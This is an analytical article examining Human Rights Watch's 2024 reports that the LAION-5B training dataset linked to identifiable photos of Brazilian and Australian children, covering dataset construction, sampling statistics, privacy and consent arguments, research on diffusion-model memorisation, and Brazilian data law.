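# Hye Jung Han's LAION-5B investigations: method, limits and reception

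## The dataset and the two reports

In June and July 2024 Hye Jung Han, a researcher at the advocacy organisation Human Rights Watch (HRW), reported that LAION-5B, a dataset used to train several AI image generators, contained links to photos of identifiable children in Brazil and Australia. The dataset lists the web addresses of 5.85 billion images, each with a caption. LAION, a German nonprofit, released it in 2022 for research. Han found links to 170 photos of Brazilian children and 190 of Australian children, including pictures of births, birthday parties and school carnivals. LAION confirmed that the dataset contained the links and promised to remove them, but it rejected parts of what HRW said about the danger and who should deal with it.

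Han specialises in children's rights and technology. According to her Human Rights Watch staff page, *Hye Jung Han*, she joined from UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, where she advised aid teams on the ethical use of data. Two years before the LAION-5B reports, she investigated the online learning products that governments recommended for schoolchildren. Human Rights Watch (2022) found that 146 of the 164 products appeared to handle data in ways that risked or infringed children's rights. These products monitored children or could do so, in most cases secretly.

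In a series of school scandals in Brazil, at least 85 girls from six states reported harassment by classmates, according to Human Rights Watch. The classmates took photos from the girls' social media profiles, used AI tools to turn them into sexually explicit deepfakes (realistic fake images of a real person) and shared the results online. Roytburg (2024) reported in the Fortune article *AI models illegally training on real children, including for explicit materials* that Han was struck by how consistent and realistic the fakes were. She asked what in the technology made such images of Brazilian children possible, which led her to the training data.

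The classmates fed the tools photos from the girls' own profiles, not from LAION-5B. But a tool can build a convincing fake around one photo only because its developers trained it on an enormous number of other people's photos, and Han wanted to know whose. Neither of her two releases names the apps the classmates used, so the connection between LAION-5B and those 85 cases is inferred from how image generators learn in general, and nobody has shown it for a particular fake.

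### How LAION built the dataset

The raw material came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has copied web pages since 2008 and publishes a new snapshot about once a month. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022), the paper that describes the dataset, puts a recent snapshot at around 3 billion pages.

LAION's software searched the code of these pages for images with alt-text, a short description that screen readers can read aloud to blind visitors and browsers can show if the image fails to load. The software kept each image's address and used the alt-text as its caption. Site owners had not written these captions for AI, and often not for human readers either. *Models All The Way Down*, Buschek and Thorp's audit of the dataset, points out that many site owners write alt-text to please search engines, and that under 40 percent of images on the web have any.

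About 300 small rented computers then downloaded the images, 10,000 links at a time. The software discarded captions of fewer than five characters, image files smaller than five kilobytes, and repeated addresses.

LAION then applied its main filter, running every remaining pair through CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a text fits a picture. CLIP turns the image into one list of numbers, *u*, and the caption into another, *v*. The score is the cosine of the angle between them, (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|), which rises as their directions get closer. LAION kept English pairs that scored at least 0.28 and all other pairs that scored at least 0.26. Schuhmann and colleagues report that this removed about 90 percent of some 50 billion candidates and left just under 6 billion.

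Buschek and Thorp calculated that raising the cut-off by only 0.01 would have removed another 937 million pairs. LAION also used CLIP to filter out suspected illegal material, and it scored each image for nudity and similar content. But no step removed an image merely because it showed a recognisable child, and people could not have done that by hand. Buschek and Thorp estimated that looking through the whole dataset at one second per image, forty hours a week, would take 781 years.

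LAION then published the surviving records. Beaumont (2022), in *LAION-5B*, the announcement of the release, lists what a record holds:

- the image's web address;
- the caption, and for some records its language;
- the image's width and height;
- the CLIP score;
- one estimate of whether the image has a watermark and another of whether it is "unsafe".

LAION-5B contains the web addresses of images, not the images themselves. A developer who wants to train on it has to download the pictures from the sites that host them, and LAION supplied a free program to do this. According to Beaumont's figures, the program could download the whole collection in a week on ten machines. If a family deletes a photo from its blog, the address in the dataset stops working, but anyone who downloaded the photo earlier still has a copy.

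### Which image generators learned from it

The best-documented case is Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model that anyone can download and run. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, written by the model's developers, reports that they first trained it for 237,000 steps on LAION-2B-en, the 2.3 billion records with English captions, and then for 194,000 steps on 170 million high-resolution images from LAION-5B. For later releases of version 1, they continued training on images that another program had rated as attractive. Stability AI, which had helped to pay for LAION-5B, trained version 2 from scratch. The company's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* describes the data as a subset of LAION-5B filtered to remove explicit pornography.

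Less is public about Midjourney, a commercial image generator. Buschek and Thorp list it among the models trained partly on LAION-5B, and a lawsuit supports them. In its *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Request for Non-LAION Training Datasets* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California considered whether Midjourney had to hand over all its training datasets or only those sourced from LAION, and sided with the company. The dispute implies that at least some of the datasets came from LAION.

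LAION had warned against commercial use from the beginning. Schuhmann and colleagues recommended the dataset only for academic research and wrote that putting models trained on the unfiltered data into production "is neither safe nor responsible."

Because developers train on parts of LAION-5B, a link in the dataset does not prove that a given model learned from the photo. LAION sorted its records by caption language, and Beaumont counted 88 million in Portuguese, all outside the English part that Stable Diffusion 1 was first trained on. A Brazilian family photo with a Portuguese caption would have missed that first stage unless the language detector mislabelled it. It could still have been included in the second stage. Beaumont counted only 76 million English-caption images larger than 1,024 pixels each way, so the second stage's 170 million images of about that size almost certainly included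 some with captions in other languages. But a phone snapshot from 2010 or a still from a home video would rarely have been large enough. Australian photos with English captions could have been included from the first stage.

Han told Roytburg that the photos she found had "absolutely contributed" to the model's ability to produce realistic images of Brazilian children. It is plausible that training on photos of Brazilian children has this effect, but her evidence does not show that these 170 photos contributed to a particular model, since neither release traces a photo into a training run.

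### Stanford's search and the withdrawal

By the time Han published, LAION had already taken the dataset down for a different reason. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B included links to child sexual abuse material, which is illegal to possess. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes the search, which relied mainly on hashes, short digital fingerprints computed from image files. Child protection organisations keep lists of the hashes of known abuse images, so a file can be matched to a list without anyone opening it. Thiel also used classifiers and searches for similar images to find new candidates, which outside parties then checked. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* gives a count of 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations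 had confirmed 1,008.

LAION (2023) responded by withdrawing all its datasets for a safety review. In that review it compared LAION-5B with more than 16 million hashes from two child protection bodies, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and more from Thiel. LAION (2024) reported 2,236 matching links, including Stanford's 1,008. It called this an upper limit because many of the links were probably dead.

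The photos Han found were lawful pictures of family and school life. Collecting them may not have been lawful, however. She told Roytburg that Brazilian law forbids processing a child's personal data without a guardian's consent. No organisation keeps a list of fingerprints of ordinary family photos, so the method that worked for Stanford could not have found them, and a review built on the same lists would have left them in place. LAION removed them only because Han sent it the links.

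She sent them before going public. Stanford had not done so, by the account of LAION, which complained that it learned of the abuse images from the press a day before the report came out. The main dates run as follows:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 March 2022 | LAION announces LAION-5B |
| 19 December 2023 | LAION withdraws the dataset as news of Stanford's findings spreads |
| 20 December 2023 | Stanford publishes Thiel's report |
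| 30 May 2024 | LAION logs the links from Han |
| 1 June 2024 | LAION confirms to HRW that the photos are in the dataset |
| 10 June 2024 | HRW publishes the Brazilian findings |
| 3 July 2024 | HRW publishes the Australian findings |
| 30 August 2024 | LAION releases Re-LAION-5B, a revised dataset of about 5.5 billion records |

For almost six months before the first release, nobody could get LAION-5B from LAION, but copies that others had downloaded still existed, as did the models trained on them.

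### What Han found

The 170 Brazilian photos came from at least ten states, from Alagoas and Ceará in the north-east to Rio Grande do Sul in the far south. Human Rights Watch describes photos of babies being born into the gloved hands of doctors, small children blowing out birthday candles or dancing in their underwear at home, pupils giving a presentation and teenagers at a high school carnival.

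Many of the records also identified the child. Some had a name in the caption or in the image's web address, and others included the place and time of the photo. In one photo, a two-year-old girl touches the fingers of her newborn sister. The caption and the information embedded in the file reveal both girls' names, and the name and exact location of the hospital in Santa Catarina where the baby was born. Schuhmann and colleagues had written in LAION's own paper that people in the dataset might be identifiable through face recognition or the accompanying text.

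Children, parents and other relatives had posted some of the pictures on personal blogs and photo- and video-sharing sites. Han told Roytburg that many came from mothers' blogs or were stills from family YouTube videos with few views, and that the oldest photos went back to 1994. Some had been online for a decade before LAION-5B existed. Human Rights Watch argued that many of the pictures had been somewhat private, because few people had originally seen them and an online search did not appear to find them.

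The Australian release follows the same structure and repeats some of the same sentences. Human Rights Watch's *Australia* reports 190 photos of children, from every state and territory. They include children dressed up for Book Week, an annual event in Australian schools, and girls in swimsuits at a school swimming carnival. In one photo, two boys aged three and four hold paintbrushes in front of a mural. The caption gives their full names, their ages and the name of their preschool in Perth. Human Rights Watch could find no information about the boys anywhere else on the internet.

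Families had posted some of these pictures themselves. Others had been uploaded by schools or by photographers whom families had hired for portraits. One image, of two boys pulling faces, came from a YouTube video of teenagers celebrating the end of their exams. Its maker had set the video to "unlisted", which keeps it out of YouTube's search results.

The Australian photos also included First Nations children, whom captions identified as Anangu, Arrernte, Pitjantjatjara, Pintupi, Tiwi or Warlpiri. One photo shows a girl holding a sand goanna, a large lizard, up by its tail, and others show toddlers dancing to a song in their own language. Human Rights Watch saw a particular harm in the use of these photos because many First Nations peoples restrict the reproduction of photos of the dead during mourning, and deleting the link to a photo does not undo a model's training on it.

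In June 2024, about 50 girls in Melbourne, Australia, reported that someone had taken photos from their social media profiles and made sexually explicit fakes of them, much as the classmates had done in Brazil. HRW said its totals for both countries were likely undercounts because Han had reviewed less than 0.0001 percent of the dataset.

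## How the photos were found, and what the sample can show

Han had to find children among thousands of unrelated images and then work out who and where they were. HRW explained well, with examples, how she identified and located the children, but it barely explained how she found the photos. Most of the argument over its numbers comes from that omission.

### From a link to a child's name

Anyone who read the record could identify the two Perth preschoolers in the mural photo from the caption alone. Somebody had presumably typed the boys' details into the photo's alt-text.

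Web addresses can reveal names because many sites keep the uploaded file's name in the address. HRW described one such case in *Children’s Personal Photos Are Powering AI Exploitation*, published in Just Security. The photo's address contains a baby girl's name, and data inside the file gives the exact location of her grandparents' house in a rural town in Tennessee, where someone took the picture on a Monday afternoon six years earlier.

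Phones and cameras write this embedded data, called Exif, into each picture. It usually includes the date and time, and often the coordinates. LAION's records do not contain it, so Han must have followed the links and opened the files. For the newborn in Santa Catarina, the caption and Exif data also gave the time of the birth, a winter afternoon nine years earlier. With the names and the hospital, a stranger would know who the baby was and where and when she was born.

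Photos with such precise data are a small minority. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) examined CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion records built from Common Crawl in 2023 as a follow-up to LAION-5B. The researchers sampled 12.8 million records at random and could still download about 10 million of the images. About 102,000 of these had a location tag. The researchers re-read the tags of 5,000 and found exact latitude and longitude in 28.6 percent. That implies about 29,000 images with exact coordinates, or three in every thousand downloaded, and about 29 million if scaled up to all of CommonPool. About 6 percent of the images with exact coordinates also had a full name in the embedded data.

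To judge how private the photos had been, HRW looked for them online. Ars Technica's *AI trained on photos from kids’ entire childhood without their consent* (2024) repeats Han's remark to Wired that most were "not possible to find online through a reverse image search." Such a search looks for copies of an uploaded picture on the pages a search engine has indexed. For the photo of the Perth boys, HRW also looked for information about the children. It has not said which search engines it used or how many of the photos it checked.

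A blank result means only that the search engine had no copy to show. The page may still have been open to visitors, since Common Crawl's software had been able to copy it. Some pages may also have dropped out of the search engines between that copying, which ended in 2022, and Han's searches. But the test does show how likely a stranger was to come across a photo, and the dataset changed that likelihood. LAION had offered a tool for searching the images in LAION-5B by text. Hong and colleagues point out that the tool helped people find their own pictures and could equally help someone gather information about others. Its website is gone, but anyone with a copy of the data can still run the code.

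### How Han chose the records

HRW's fraction, less than 0.0001 percent of 5.85 billion, comes to fewer than 5,850 records. Information Age, an Australian technology news site, gives the sample size as 5,850, as does the ABC's technology reporter, Lavoipierre (2024), in *The world's biggest AI models were trained using images of Australian kids*. That figure may have been calculated from HRW's percentage rather than counted, since it is exactly one millionth of the dataset. In Ars Technica's *AI trains on kids’ photos even when parents use strict privacy settings* (2024), Han described "a random sample size of about 5,000 photos."

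In statistics, a sample is random only if every record has the same known chance of being in it. Han may have used the word in its everyday sense of "without a plan". According to Lavoipierre, the subjects in the sample ranged "from potatoes to planets to people". A random sample would have that kind of variety, but so might the results of searching the dataset for a few everyday words.

Human Rights Watch did not describe how it selected the photos in either release. It repeated the Australian findings to a Senate committee later in July, this time with footnotes, but again did not describe how it selected the photos (Human Rights Watch, 2024).

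It is also unclear whether the Brazilian and Australian photos came from one sample. Human Rights Watch's later article, *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse*, gives the same "less than 0.0001 percent" for both countries together, whereas two separate samples of 5,850 would have doubled the fraction. The Australian release also dates LAION's confirmation of the photos to 1 June, before HRW had published anything on either country, which suggests that LAION had both sets of links by then. This timing is hard to reconcile with Lavoipierre's report that the researchers were looking into the AI supply chain after the deepfake case near Melbourne, because the girls in that case came forward only in June.

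Han told Ars Technica that the version she examined dated from before LAION withdrew the dataset. She did not say whose copy it was or whether it was complete. If it held only the English-caption records, for example, even a random sample would represent those 2.3 billion records, not all of LAION-5B.

### What 190 photos in 5,850 records imply

Suppose that the sample was random. The share of photos of Australian children is then

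*p* = 190 / 5,850 = 0.0325, or 3.2 percent.

The standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/5,850), is 0.0023. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 2.8 to 3.7 percent. Applying the sample proportion to all 5.85 billion records gives about 190 million photos of identifiable Australian children, with a range of roughly 163 to 217 million.

Australia has about 5.7 million people under 18, so this would be more than 30 photos for every child. Some of the photos show people who are now adults, which lowers the figure, but not nearly enough to make it plausible. The Brazilian result has the same problem, since 170 photos in 5,850 records would mean 170 million in the dataset, almost twice the 88 million records that LAION counted as having Portuguese captions.

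The CommonPool audit allows another rough check. Amazon's face detection program found faces in about 19,000 of 100,000 random images. Hong and colleagues examined 854 images with human faces and judged that 48 of them, or 5.6 percent, clearly showed a child under 13. If that share held for all 19,000, about 1 percent of the 100,000 images would show a young child from any country. The 854 images were not typical, because CommonPool's own face detector had missed the faces in them, and the count leaves out teenagers. Even so, Australian children alone seem unlikely to make up 3.2 percent of a dataset from the same source. An earlier HRW review found children even more often, with 41 children's photos in 600 images, or nearly 7 percent, according to the Just Security article.

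Han told Ars Technica that one would expect more photos of cats than of children. She told Lavoipierre that children seemed to be over-represented in the dataset, which was "indeed quite strange", and she thought this might help to explain why image generators depict children so realistically. A simpler explanation for the apparent over-representation is that photos of children made up a far larger share of her selection than of the dataset as a whole.

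In statistics, enrichment is how many times more common the photos are in the selection than in the whole dataset. If the enrichment is *E*, the dataset contains 190 million / *E* photos of this kind.

| Enrichment | Implied photos of Australian children in LAION-5B | Number to expect in a random sample of 5,850 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (random sample) | 190,000,000 | 190 |
| 100 | 1,900,000 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 190,000 | 0.19 |
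| 10,000 | 19,000 | 0.019 |
| 1,000,000 | 190 | 0.00019 |

Searching the text for Australian schools or towns, or looking through records from family blogs, could easily produce a sample with a much higher share of Australian photos than the full dataset. Restricting the search to English captions, which make up about two fifths of the dataset, could raise that share by a factor of 2.5 at most, which would not be enough. HRW has not said whether Han did any of these things.

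A targeted search would have been the sensible way to find examples. If LAION-5B contained 190,000 such photos, Han would have had to look through about 3 million random records to find 100 of them. However, the results of a targeted search cannot be scaled up to the whole dataset unless the researcher knows how much more often the search finds such photos than random sampling would, and nobody knows that figure here.

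HRW's claim that its totals were undercounts is nevertheless well supported. The 190 photos could be the full total only if Han had found every one while looking at a millionth of the dataset, and no search of this kind is that thorough. Many captions would not mention Australia, and a photo with a caption like "Emma's birthday" would turn up only by luck. There are very probably many more photos, but the evidence does not support any particular total, whether in the thousands or in the millions.

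LAION objected to the sample's size and to how it was chosen. It told Information Age that claims based on "very small, handpicked samples" were not representative and could not support "any serious conclusions". It told Lavoipierre that the amounts of data were too tiny to draw conclusions from. The complaint about size is weak. If the sample had been random, 5,850 records would have been plenty to measure something that makes up 3 percent of the dataset, as the narrow interval shows.

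LAION's complaint that HRW handpicked its examples is stronger, but LAION has not shown that it is true. Its log lists only the links HRW sent, and a list of finds looks handpicked whatever method the researcher used. If LAION is right, HRW cannot say how common such photos are, but it can still say that the dataset links to them, because LAION checked the links and confirmed it.

### The counts do not agree

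HRW and LAION have published several numbers, and they count different things:

| Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 41 photos | Children's photos among 600 images | HRW in Just Security |
| 170 photos | Photos of Brazilian children | HRW, June 2024 |
| 190 photos | Photos of Australian children | HRW, July 2024 |
| 399 links | 41 in HRW's first report to LAION, 358 in its second | LAION, August 2024 |
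| 720 children | 358 Brazilian and 362 Australian children | HRW, after the release of Re-LAION-5B |

The 41 links in HRW's first report to LAION almost certainly lead to the 41 photos from the smaller review. HRW's later counts of children are also consistent with its earlier counts of photos if the photos show about two children each, on average. Some do show more than one child, such as those of the sisters in Santa Catarina and the boys in Perth.

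LAION gives 358 as the number of links in Human Rights Watch's second report, but Human Rights Watch gives it as the number of Brazilian children. These may be different quantities that happen to be equal, or somebody may have confused them. The second report may have covered both Brazil and Australia, since the 170 Brazilian and 190 Australian photos add up to 360, only two more than 358. That would fit the June date in the Australian release and explain why LAION's log has no separate entry for Australia, although LAION said it had removed the Australian links. Neither side has confirmed this.

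They also disagree about how many of the links mattered. LAION wrote that it found private information in only some of the 399, and that it removed all the matching links as a precaution. It did not say how many it meant or what it counted as private. HRW counted photos of identifiable children, and a clear face without a name might meet its standard but not LAION's. The difference hardly matters for the estimate above. If only half of the 190 photos qualified, a random sample would still imply 95 million in the dataset.

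### Methods that can support a total

LAION could count the abuse images because it checked every record in the dataset. In early 2023, it had computed a fingerprint of each image file to guard against people swapping the pictures behind the links. The safety review compared these fingerprints with lists of known abuse images. LAION reports 1,129 matches from the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's list, 18 from the Internet Watch Foundation's and 1,714 from Thiel's. The lists overlapped, so the total was 2,236 links, or one record in 2.6 million.

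LAION used this result to reject higher estimates that others had drawn from Stanford's partial search. SiliconANGLE, for instance, inferred in *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) that the dataset probably contained thousands more such images, because Stanford had checked only part of it. For images already on the lists, LAION's count is much better evidence than this inference.

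LAION overstates its result when it calls 2,236 an upper limit for all suspected abuse material in the dataset. The hashes it used match only identical files, so they miss resized copies of known images and any image that no organisation has yet listed. 404 Media reported that Stanford had also used perceptual hashes, which can still match after small changes to a picture.

Lavoipierre reports that HRW found no new abuse images in its sample. At the counted rate of one record in 2.6 million, a random sample of 5,850 records would contain a listed image about once in 450 tries, so finding none is no evidence of how many the dataset contains.

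Family photos are not on any such list, so their total has to be estimated from a sample. For example, in the CommonPool audit, Hong and colleagues knew that their 12.8 million records were a random thousandth of the dataset, so they could multiply what they found by a thousand and calculate the margin of error.

To do this for résumés, the researchers used software to read the text inside the images and pick out 3,770 that contained words such as "curriculum vitae", 3,634 of which could still be downloaded. They looked at these and kept 805 legible documents that were not obviously fake. Then they searched for each person online and accepted a match only if at least three details agreed, such as a job title, a city and a graduation year. That left 168 résumés, from which they estimated that CommonPool contains between 136,000 and 200,000. They regard this as a lower bound because the keywords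 missed some résumés and some real people have no public profile.

Hong and colleagues used a smaller sample to estimate how many faces CommonPool's download program misses, since it blurs only those that the dataset makers' software detected. They ran Amazon's detector on 100,000 random images and checked by eye the 1,445 in which only Amazon's detector had found a face. Of these, 854 showed a human face, and the rest were drawings or errors. The researchers estimate that the whole dataset contains 100 to 119 million images with unblurred faces.

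Those 100,000 images are less than 0.001 percent of CommonPool, only about eight times the fraction of LAION-5B that Han reviewed. The estimate is sound because the researchers chose the images at random and described how they did it.

They were more careful with children's data. A keyword search turned up a child's passport, children's birth certificates and a photo of an unconscious child in a hospital bed, captioned with the child's full name and condition. They presented these as individual cases and did not estimate how many more there were. They also looked at 315 records from websites that take part in US programmes for protecting children's privacy online, and found a child's face in 14.

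Scaled up in the same way, the 48 young children among the 854 unblurred faces imply about 6 million such images in CommonPool, with a 95 percent range of roughly 4.5 to 8 million. This estimate covers only children under 13 whose faces the blurring software missed, and most of the unblurred faces were small and of low quality. It is strong evidence that datasets made from Common Crawl contain millions of photos of children, but it does not show how many of the children are Australian or Brazilian, or how many a stranger could identify.

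## Whether photos on open web pages are free to collect

LAION told Information Age that everything HRW had found was "publicly available", and that for some unknown reason HRW wanted to pretend otherwise. Human Rights Watch had written that many of the photos "previously had a measure of privacy". Both statements can be true, because people use "public" for at least four different things:

- anyone who has the photo's address can open it;
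- someone without the address can find it by searching;
- whoever posted the photo meant strangers to see it;
- the child's family agreed to its use for training AI.

HRW named several kinds of source for the photos but did not say how many came from each. Four of them compare as follows:

| Source | Opens with the link | Turns up in a search | Meant for strangers | Agreed to for AI training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
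| Parent's blog | Yes | Often not, according to HRW | Probably not | No |
| School website | Yes | Unclear | Often | No |
| Hired photographer's gallery | Yes | Unclear | Depends on the gallery | No |
| Unlisted YouTube video | Yes | Not on YouTube | No | No |

Judgments about what strangers intended when they posted images are partly guesswork. Han told Roytburg that the people who uploaded family videos very likely wanted to share them only with family and friends, but she seems to have judged this from the kind of account and the low view counts. A school may put pictures of a swimming carnival on its website partly to attract new families. A photographer may use a family's portraits as advertising, or may keep them in an online gallery and send the address only to that family.

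The evidence about consent to AI training is firmer. Schuhmann and colleagues stated in the datasheet for their 2022 paper, a standard questionnaire about a dataset, that LAION had not notified the people in the data, and families who did not know about the collection could not have agreed to it.

### LAION's argument that it only listed links

LAION has not set out its argument in steps, but its public statements amount to this:

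1. LAION-5B contains links and captions, not photos.
2. Every link led to a file on the open web.
3. Listing an address that anyone could already open exposes nothing new.
4. The privacy problem therefore lies with the site that hosts the photo, and deleting the link does not solve it.

The first premise correctly describes what LAION published. But the captions are personal data too when they contain a child's full name, as the one for the Perth mural photo did. LAION also handled the photos, at least briefly, because it had to download them to score them with CLIP.

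According to the datasheet, people who wanted a photo removed should ask the hosting site to delete it, after which it would be "automatically removed from LAION-5B". Deleting the photo makes it unavailable if nobody has already downloaded it, but the caption and web address, including any name in them, stay in every copy of the dataset.

The third premise is the weakest. A stranger who had never heard of a family's blog was unlikely to come across its photos. Once LAION had listed the photos' web addresses, any developer could download them in bulk. This changed who received the photos and what they did with them, even though nobody had to break a password.

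In its 2022 datasheet, LAION wrote that it had collected the data on the assumption that anything it found was "intended to be shared freely", but conceded that some sites might have put confidential data online. It argued that "users consent to their sites being crawled" because Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner can tell automated programs which pages to leave alone. LAION added that the people in a photo might not have agreed to its upload.

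This is a weak form of consent, because a site without a robots.txt file counts as open, and a parent who posts on a large blogging platform usually has little or no control over the file. Still, LAION was not alone in treating reachable data as fair to use. It consulted the University of Washington's office for research on human subjects, which replied that the project needed no ethics review because the data was public and LAION did not intervene with the people in it.

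Privacy law can still protect a photo that anyone can open online. In CHOICE's *Photos of Australian kids found in huge AI training data set*, the law scholar Katharine Kemp points to a 2021 ruling against Clearview AI, a company that scraped faces from websites for a facial recognition tool. Australia's information commissioner held that the photos were personal and sensitive information even though they were already online. Kemp thinks there are "potentially strong arguments" that LAION broke the same law. The comparison is imperfect because Clearview built a tool for identifying people, while LAION provided no way to identify them by face.

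### Photos missing from the public sites

HRW also made the stronger claim that some of the photos were "not possible to find on the publicly accessible versions of these websites". LAION denied that the dataset linked to anything outside the public internet. HRW did not name the sites, so outsiders cannot check its claim.

Every link in LAION-5B came from Common Crawl, whose crawler was able to open a page that displayed or referred to the image. LAION filtered the data between September 2021 and January 2022, and wrote in the datasheet that it could not guarantee that links would stay the same. Han could apparently still open the image file in 2024, but by then a school could have deleted a news item, or a photographer could have put a gallery behind a login, while the file stayed on the server at its old address.

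The page may also have been open all along, with no menu on the site leading to it. A photographer might email a family the link to such a gallery, and a crawler could still find it if someone posted the link elsewhere. Under either explanation, the file was reachable, as LAION says, but a visitor browsing the site could not find it, as HRW says. Nothing HRW has published suggests that a crawler got past a password.

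The YouTube video is a clearer case because its maker set it to "unlisted", which keeps it out of search and off the creator's own page, according to Scripps News. Scripps News overstates the protection by calling such settings "strict", since anyone with the link can watch an unlisted video and share the link, whereas YouTube's "private" setting admits only invited accounts. Still, choosing "unlisted" is good evidence that the maker did not want strangers to watch.

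HRW has not explained how a still from this video got into the dataset. YouTube keeps a preview image of each video at a public web address, and other websites can display it. If someone had posted the video on a blog or forum, Common Crawl could have copied that page without visiting YouTube. LAION's computers would then have fetched the preview from YouTube's server to score it.

YouTube's terms of service, as HRW describes them, prohibit harvesting information that might identify a person, including images of faces, except in certain circumstances. HRW said the case appeared to violate these terms, and YouTube did not respond to its request for comment. In April 2024, YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, said in relation to OpenAI's video generator, Sora, that scraping by a third party would be a "clear violation" of the terms (Fortune, 2024). He was talking about copying whole videos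 and transcripts, and YouTube has not said whether it would treat a single preview image the same way.

### Whether a model can reproduce a child's photo

Training could add a new harm if a model reproduced the photos for its users. Human Rights Watch wrote that models trained on LAION-5B can output exact duplicates of their training images, including medical records and photos of real people. LAION denied that such models could leak private information or easily produce identical copies.

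In its Senate submission, Human Rights Watch cited two sources for the claim. One was an Ars Technica story about an artist who found private medical photos in a training dataset, but their presence there is not evidence that any model reproduced them. The other was a research paper on memorisation, a trained model's ability to reproduce a training image almost exactly.

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nicholas Carlini, Milad Nasr, Jamie Hayes and colleagues tried to recover training images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They looked for near-duplicates among the model's 160 million training images, because earlier work had found that models memorise repeated images far more often. They then generated 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated images, or 175 million pictures in all. A model normally produces a different picture each time, so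 if at least 10 of the 500 were almost identical, the researchers suspected that the model was copying a training image.

They then measured the distance between each suspect and the training images:

ℓ(*a*, *b*) = √(Σ(*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*)² / *d*)

Here *a* and *b* are two images, each written as a list of *d* pixel values and scaled so that the distance between them ranges from 0 to 1. The researchers counted two images as copies if the distance was 0.15 or less. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG produces a distance of about 0.02 from the original.

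The researchers found 94 copies by this measure and, when they also judged by eye, 109, or about one for every 3,200 captions. In 58 percent of them the main subject was a recognisable person. The attack worked mostly on images with at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data, but the researchers had deliberately searched among duplicates. A snapshot from a family blog would usually have one copy or a few.

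Nasr and colleagues also tried to recover images unlike anything else in the training data, which a model might memorise even without duplicates. They recovered none of the 10,000 most unusual images from Stable Diffusion. They recovered 3 of 500 from Imagen, a larger Google model, and each had appeared only once in the training data. So a photo can be recovered even if it isn't duplicated, but this depends heavily on the model. The researchers thought Imagen memorised more because it had more capacity and trained for longer on a smaller dataset.

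Later research has not produced anything like a flood of private photos from models trained on LAION-5B:

- *GenAI Confessions*: the researchers used 74 images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 appeared to have memorised and 10 that Midjourney 6 did. *GenAI Confessions* (2025) describes the 74 as a tiny fraction of LAION-5B, and the Midjourney set included recognisable celebrities.
- *MMDT*: the researchers gave several image generators captions from training data and compared the results with the originals. *MMDT* (2025) reports no evident pixel-level copying, but strong "concept-level" memorisation. Six models also reproduced the watermark of the photo agency Getty Images.
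- *Privacy Attacks*: newer image generators that build a picture piece by piece were easier to attack. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025) reports up to 698 recovered training images from only 5,000 attempts. But the researchers supplied part of each image first, so an attacker would already need a piece of the child's photo.

Memorisation is still a problem. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) presents a way to steer a model away from a memorised image during generation. It argues that preventing memorisation during training is often unrealistic, since many developers build on models that others have trained. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that earlier attacks needed outside help, such as access to the training set or captions; LAION-5B provided the captions.

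HRW was therefore right that a model trained on LAION data can reproduce a photo of a real person. If LAION meant that this cannot happen, it was wrong, but its claim that this does not happen easily is better supported. Neither side has reported testing any of the photos Han found. The photos' captions would have been the obvious prompts to try, though existing research suggests that most such attempts would fail.

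### Whether the photos helped to make the deepfakes

A model can learn from a photo without copying it. If a model trained on a family picture is given a caption about a girl's birthday, it might draw a convincing girl at a birthday party who is not any particular person. That would fit *MMDT*'s finding about concepts.

Han's remark that the photos "absolutely contributed" to realistic images of Brazilian children makes more sense as a claim about all photos of Brazilian children than about the 170 she found. Even if all 170 had been in the second stage of Stable Diffusion's training, they would have made up one in a million of the images used, and removing them would almost certainly have made no visible difference. The model's ability to draw children comes from all the photos of children together, so removing every one of them probably would have made a visible difference, although nobody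 has published that experiment for Stable Diffusion.

In *NAMESAKES*, Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether image generators can produce a particular person's face from the name alone. They tested the names of more than a thousand public figures of widely varying fame, along with altered, less famous names. The models produced realistic likenesses of some people but invented faces for names they did not recognise. The study did not test private children, but if a child's name appeared in only one caption, the models probably would not recognise it.

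Making a fake of a particular girl therefore normally requires a photo of her, which the user supplies, as happened in the Brazilian and Melbourne cases. Information Age noted that it was unclear which systems the alleged Melbourne offender had used. Yet Human Rights Watch later wrote that developers had trained models on the images it found, and that people had then used those models to make sexually explicit deepfakes of other children. It had some evidence that people had made such images with models trained on LAION-5B, but did not connect those models to the school cases.

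The better version of HRW's argument is that training on children's photos could still have made the fakes more convincing. But a girl in one of these schools would have been just as exposed if LAION-5B had contained none of her photos, because the risk came from a tool that could draw children realistically and a classmate with access to her profile.

### How Brazilian law treats the question

Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD, has an article on children. In *O caso ANPD v. Meta*, Lima and Augustini interpret it as requiring that any use of a child's data be in the child's best interest and have specific, prominent consent from at least one parent. Han described the law to Roytburg in much the same way.

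The national data protection authority, the ANPD, reads the law less strictly. Data Privacy Brasil (2024), a research group, notes that the ANPD issued a ruling in 2023 on which legal grounds apply to children's data. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil*, an organisation may also rely on its "legitimate interests", a ground that does not require consent. It must then document what it took the child's best interest to be, how it weighed that against its own interest, and why the risk to the child is not excessive. LAION did not ask parents for consent, and in the part of the datasheet meant for an analysis of the effects on the people in the data, it discussed bias and stereotypes instead.

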